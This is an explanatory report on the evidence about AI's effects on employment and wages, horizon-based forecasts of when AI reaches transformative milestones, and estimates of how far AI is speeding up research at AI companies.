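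SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, calculated that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at June to August 2026, when new graduates look for work, and found no significant rise in their unemployment compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees.

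*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper from the same month, found that new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. This differs from the previous result, but both can be true. An accounting graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed. If the most exposed majors produce a fifth of all graduates, a 5-point drop in their employment lowers employment among all graduates by only 1 point. In a survey of 2,000 recent graduates each year, with 6% unemployed, a change of less than about 1.5 points could easily be chance.

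*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, gives the largest estimate of missing jobs. It reports that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend implied. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. As in the payroll study, the shortfall came from reduced hiring.

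The 1.5 million figure assumes that the trend would have continued. Actual employment is about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million on trend, so a slowdown in white-collar growth of about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019, whatever its cause, would explain the whole gap. The timing also weakens the case for AI as the cause, because the best model in April 2023 was GPT-4, which had a 50% horizon of a few minutes. The researchers name interest rates and the end of pandemic-era hiring as possible contributors.

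Official surveys are too small to track young software developers or customer support workers precisely from month to month. The payroll study found substantial declines in both groups. Changes are milder in the wider dashboard that the study feeds into. Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, reports that employment in highly exposed occupations grew 0.1% in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed. Job postings vary more than employment. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) shows that the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations narrowed from 40% in July to 29% in September. Because the gap can change this much in two months, a single month's figure is weak evidence of a trend.

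The effect on wages is more disputed. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, found the reverse of the payroll study: real wage growth fell by 6.7% in occupations that use AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was concentrated among low-paid workers, especially in services, while top earners saw no significant change. AI is not at its most capable in low-paid service jobs, so something else may have slowed wage growth there after 2023.

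The economist Jason Furman estimates that output per hour has grown by about 2.8% a year since 2023, Particle.news reports. It grew by about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. AI may have contributed to this large acceleration, but the figure doesn't show how much of the growth came from AI rather than other investment, or whether workers were replaced or became more productive.

### Whether people hand work over or share it

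Anthropic's Economic Index samples Claude conversations to show how people use AI. It counts a conversation as automation if the user gives Claude a task and takes the result, and as augmentation if the user and Claude work on it together. In November 2025, 52% of conversations were augmentation and 45% automation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly by February.

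Among companies that build Claude into their own software, Anthropic classed 77% of use as automation in its September 2025 report. This use is more likely to replace labor, because a program can send Claude thousands of invoices without anyone typing a request.

Neither percentage is a share of jobs or of work. If the accountant asks Claude for a summary table and pastes it into her report, the index records automation, though she chose the figures and still has to check them. Augmentation can also lead an employer to cut jobs. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) comes closer to what an employer would need to know. It rates a job as more exposed if people already use Claude for its tasks at work, especially in automated ways, and if those tasks make up more of the job.

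### What size of effect the data could reveal

A study will usually detect an effect only if it is at least about 2.8 times the standard error. For young workers in the payroll data, that means a gap of about 10 percentage points without adjustments, or 16 after adjusting for education, interest rates and remote work. AI could therefore have reduced employment in the most exposed jobs by 5% or even 10%, and a study that made all three adjustments would probably not detect it. The Danish study is much more precise, but only about differences between users and non-users.

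Even the full payroll gap would be hard to see in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. A 21-point difference in growth for young workers in those occupations equals at most 1.2% of total employment in the sample, which grew by 6%. If AI did all the missing workers' tasks, output per hour would rise by about 0.3 percentage points a year, a small part of the recent acceleration. The Yale Budget Lab could therefore find nothing unusual even if AI caused the whole gap.

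The periods these datasets cover matter as much as their sample sizes. The Danish records end two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of an hour. They describe people typing questions into chatbots, so they contain almost no information about agents that can work through a task alone. The payroll data run to June 2026, still before GPT-6 Astra and the first reports of week-long horizons.

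The decline in young workers' jobs did not accelerate, as it should have if longer horizons were already driving it. The gap reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, growing by almost half a point a month. It then grew slightly more slowly, by 4 points in the next 11 months, while horizons went from a few hours to more than 16 hours. Either much of the gap has other causes, or employers act on better AI so slowly that hiring in early 2026 still reflected the models of a year or two before.

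## Forecasts of transformative impact

Payroll records that end in June 2026 can't show how employers will use agents that can finish a week's work. Forecasters extend current trends to estimate when AI will reach some milestone on the way to transformative impact, meaning an effect on growth or work comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Each group defines its own milestone, so their dates can't be compared directly.

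### Turning a horizon into a date

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has one of the most detailed forecasts. The forecast's first major milestone is the Automated Coder. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the same update, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

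A forecast based on horizons needs a starting horizon, a target and a growth rate. The project cut its target from an 80% horizon of three years to one year, or about 2,000 working hours. Suppose the best models' 80% horizon on benchmarks is now 6.6 hours, Naam's estimate for models like those OpenAI used internally. Reaching 2,000 hours would take 8.2 doublings, which at 3.6 months each means about 30 months, with the target reached in mid-2029. Keeping the three-year target would add less than six months.

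Changes in the growth rate matter more. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a year of work in 21 months and becomes infinite after 36. If each takes 10% more time, reaching a year of work takes 43 months. An infinite horizon makes sense for an AI that could do everything people can do, because it would not fall behind them at any task length. Thomas Kwa of METR considers this a good argument that growth will eventually speed up, but there is little data on how much. He found that changing only the parameter that sets how much harder each doubling is than the last could move the project's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

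The horizon needed for large projects is also uncertain. Cotra suggests that most year-long software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, teams of agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could handle projects of any size. An 80-hour horizon at 80% success is 3.6 doublings away, or 13 months. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project into pieces that need no shared understanding might itself be a two-month task.

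A one-year target partly allows for the gap between benchmarks and real work. If real-work horizons are 33 times shorter, as Naam estimated for OpenAI, an AI with a one-year horizon on benchmarks would have a horizon of about 60 hours on a company's own projects. That might be enough by Cotra's reasoning, but the AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon clearly corresponds to an Automated Coder.

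In August 2026, the project therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the amount above 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in 21 months, reaching that level in May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, the low end of what METR measured in its follow-up trial, would delay this to spring 2030. METR thinks its measurement was too low, and Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4 in an April survey.

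All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced those choices. Their forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they don't predict when an accounting firm would adopt the resulting AI.

### What a gap of 33 times does to the date

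If benchmark and real-work horizons grow at the same rate, the gap between them delays every milestone by the same amount:

delay = doubling time × log₂(gap)

The table starts from 80% horizons of 6.6 hours on benchmarks and 12 minutes on real work, a 33-fold gap. If real-work horizons double every 3.6 months, they reach today's benchmark level in 18 months. If they double only once a year, they take five years, and longer targets take more time.

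| 80% horizon to reach | Benchmarks, doubling every 3.6 months | Real work, doubling every 3.6 months | Real work, doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 hours | Now | 1.5 years | 5 years |
| 40 hours | 9 months | 2.3 years | 7.6 years |
| 2,000 hours | 2.5 years | 4 years | 13 years |

A fixed gap therefore matters much less than slower growth. Even a 1,000-fold gap would add only three years if the two horizons grew at the same rate. OpenAI's internal data suggest that they roughly do at 50% success, though perhaps not at 80%.

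### Automating AI research first

AI could also transform the economy without first replacing workers in most occupations. If it replaced the researchers at a few AI companies, those companies could improve their models much faster, and the better models might overcome the remaining obstacles in other occupations. An AI that now makes too many bookkeeping errors or can't operate old software might need only a few months of this faster progress to overcome those problems. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues report that some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

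The best evidence for the first reading comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

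METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence of AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Tuning models to benchmarks, or unusually slow progress at Anthropic before October 2025, could also have inflated the estimated acceleration.

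Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, saying it could help other developers. A new technique can also speed up progress without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

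METR's assessment greatly shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The team used several methods to estimate the date:

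| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research speed-up relative to benchmark scores | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

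The earliest date is also the least reliable. In August, even the project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. Keeping only the runs in which it did leaves a small, unusual subset of the model's forecasts. If the model failed to predict the speed-up because its structure is wrong, those runs could also be wrong about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary.

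In October 2026, Google reported no significant end-to-end speed-up in its own research from AI. According to Decrypt, Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview reported by The News International on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called the use of AI to build its successors a major factor in recent gains.

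Anthropic and Google could both be right about October if Anthropic's researchers had better models or used them more effectively. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers combined is consistent with a speed-up at only some companies.

### Computing power and judgment as bottlenecks

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a large increase in research labor may produce a much smaller increase in the speed of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to the implied increase in research labor. Training compute also improves models, so if AI doubled the speed of overall progress, it must have made algorithmic progress two to three times as fast. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so AI would have multiplied labor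 by four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

A tenfold increase is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own index, in which Claude led only 26% of research and development work in August. Even if Claude did that share instantly, researchers would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast to work ten times as fast overall. Claude had improved by October, and researchers may have shifted towards the work it speeds up most, but either the tenfold figure is too high or the index leaves out much of Claude's help.

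More computing power could explain part of the difference. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, doubling progress takes 3.5 times as much labor if research compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if research compute doubles too. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Taking that into account reduces AI's estimated share of the acceleration from 80% to below 50%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because research compute also includes the many experiments that never become part of a finished model.

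Both formulas assume that enough labor can always make up for scarce computing power, which is false if the two are strong complements. With labor's share at 55% and research compute fixed, the weak-link formula limits the speed-up from unlimited AI labor to 2.2 times at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and to 1.4 times at 0.3. If AI labor alone had already made algorithmic progress two to three times as fast, the elasticity would have to be above 0.3. But if much of that speed-up came from more computing power, experiments could still become a bottleneck soon.

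*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis, so this is another conclusion that outsiders can't check.

Judgment may also be a bottleneck. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

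This limit may not last long. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research judgment on tasks with verifiable answers. If judgment on open-ended questions improves as quickly, people will stop being essential to research soon after AI can do the rest of it. If it improves more slowly, companies will rely on the same few people to choose among many more experiments.

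### The case for slower change

Some researchers expect AI to have large effects but think people and organizations will determine how quickly those effects come. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative technology and take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider both transformative and normal.

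This argument is strongest for ordinary employers. A better model can make fewer errors in the accountant's books, but it can't by itself change audit law, replace a company's software or persuade the finance director to trust it. In the US, a doctor would still have to read every mammogram. Changing laws, replacing software and building trust could take years, even if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in 2027.

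The argument is weaker for AI companies, whose staff adopt new models almost immediately. New companies could also organize their work around AI from the start and take customers from slower competitors, so AI could replace labor even where existing employers don't change. A new company could offer cheap bookkeeping within months, though it would still need clients' trust and, for audits, a licensed accountant.

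Surveys of forecasters also point to later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reports a median answer of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

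The condition makes these dates earlier. An expert who gave a 20% chance that AI wouldn't reach the milestone this century, and otherwise agreed with the median, would give it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, outperforming even top experts at virtually every task. Their milestone is harder to reach, so the two groups disagree even more than their dates suggest.

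Timing may explain part of the difference, because the survey came before METR's assessment of Anthropic and the first reports of week-long horizons. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Neither factor seems large enough to explain a gap of two decades.

Economic simulations show why forecasters can agree about AI's current abilities but disagree about its effects. In Epoch AI's GATE model, investment in computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, which raises output and pays for more investment. The date of full automation depends on how much computing power it requires, which nobody knows, so the model can't show that this feedback loop will start soon. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth likewise ranged from barely faster to explosive, depending largely on how quickly firms automated tasks.

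### Which forecasts have been wrong

Recent forecasts by people who follow AI closely have often underestimated its progress. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks in METR's suite at least once, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. If the best models have now reached about 40 hours, her first forecast was too low, but progress may still fall short of the revised one. Going from 40 to 100 hours takes almost five months at the current rate.

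Forecasts of research speed-ups were also too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. METR's central estimate is well above that range for Anthropic, but only slightly above it for all developers.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* also wrongly predicted that China would have consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026. Many forecasters have so far underestimated technical progress, but this is little evidence of who is right about labor replacement, since most of these forecasts concerned what AI could do on benchmarks or inside AI companies.

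### What to watch by the end of 2028

The two views imply different results on several measures that companies and researchers already collect. The horizon figures below start from 12 minutes, Naam's estimate for OpenAI's agents.

| Measure | Result that would favor fast change | Result that would favor slow change |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | About 20 hours, from doubling every 3.6 months | About 50 minutes, from doubling once a year |
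| Share of Anthropic's research led by Claude | More than half by mid-2027 and nearly all by 2028 | Growth stalls at work that needs judgment |
| Pace of AI progress | Well above twice the old rate, at several companies | Falls back when research compute stops growing as fast |
| Researchers at AI companies | Companies stop hiring them or dismiss them | Companies keep hiring as AI improves |
| AI companies' revenue | Keeps growing about eightfold a year or faster | Growth returns to around threefold a year |

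Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue shows that customers find AI valuable, but not whether they use it to replace workers. If revenue kept growing eightfold a year, it would soon have to come from budgets that now pay for labor, because companies spend far more on wages than on software.

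Some forecasts can be tested sooner. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this forecast will be clearly falsified by the middle of the year. It predicts that by early 2027, AI will instead succeed more often than not at tasks that would take a skilled research engineer without much context a full day. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, so even this more modest forecast could be slightly too fast.

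METR (2025) used a stricter test in a survey of forecasters. It asked about a two-year period before 2029 in which AI progresses three times as fast as it did between 2018 and 2024, making a year's worth of progress every four months. Anthropic's current pace would not meet this test, and the period would have to begin by the end of 2026.

Benchmarks will be less useful for deciding between the two views, because both sides expect scores to keep rising. Kinniment and colleagues also concluded in November that AI's abilities were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

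Employment figures before 2028 may not help much in telling whether the faster or slower view is right. If AI companies automate their own research first, white-collar employment could look normal until shortly before AI can replace most of it. Employment would also look normal over that period under the slower view. A sharp fall in office jobs by the end of 2028 would be strong evidence against the slower view, but the lack of one in 2027 would be little evidence for either view.
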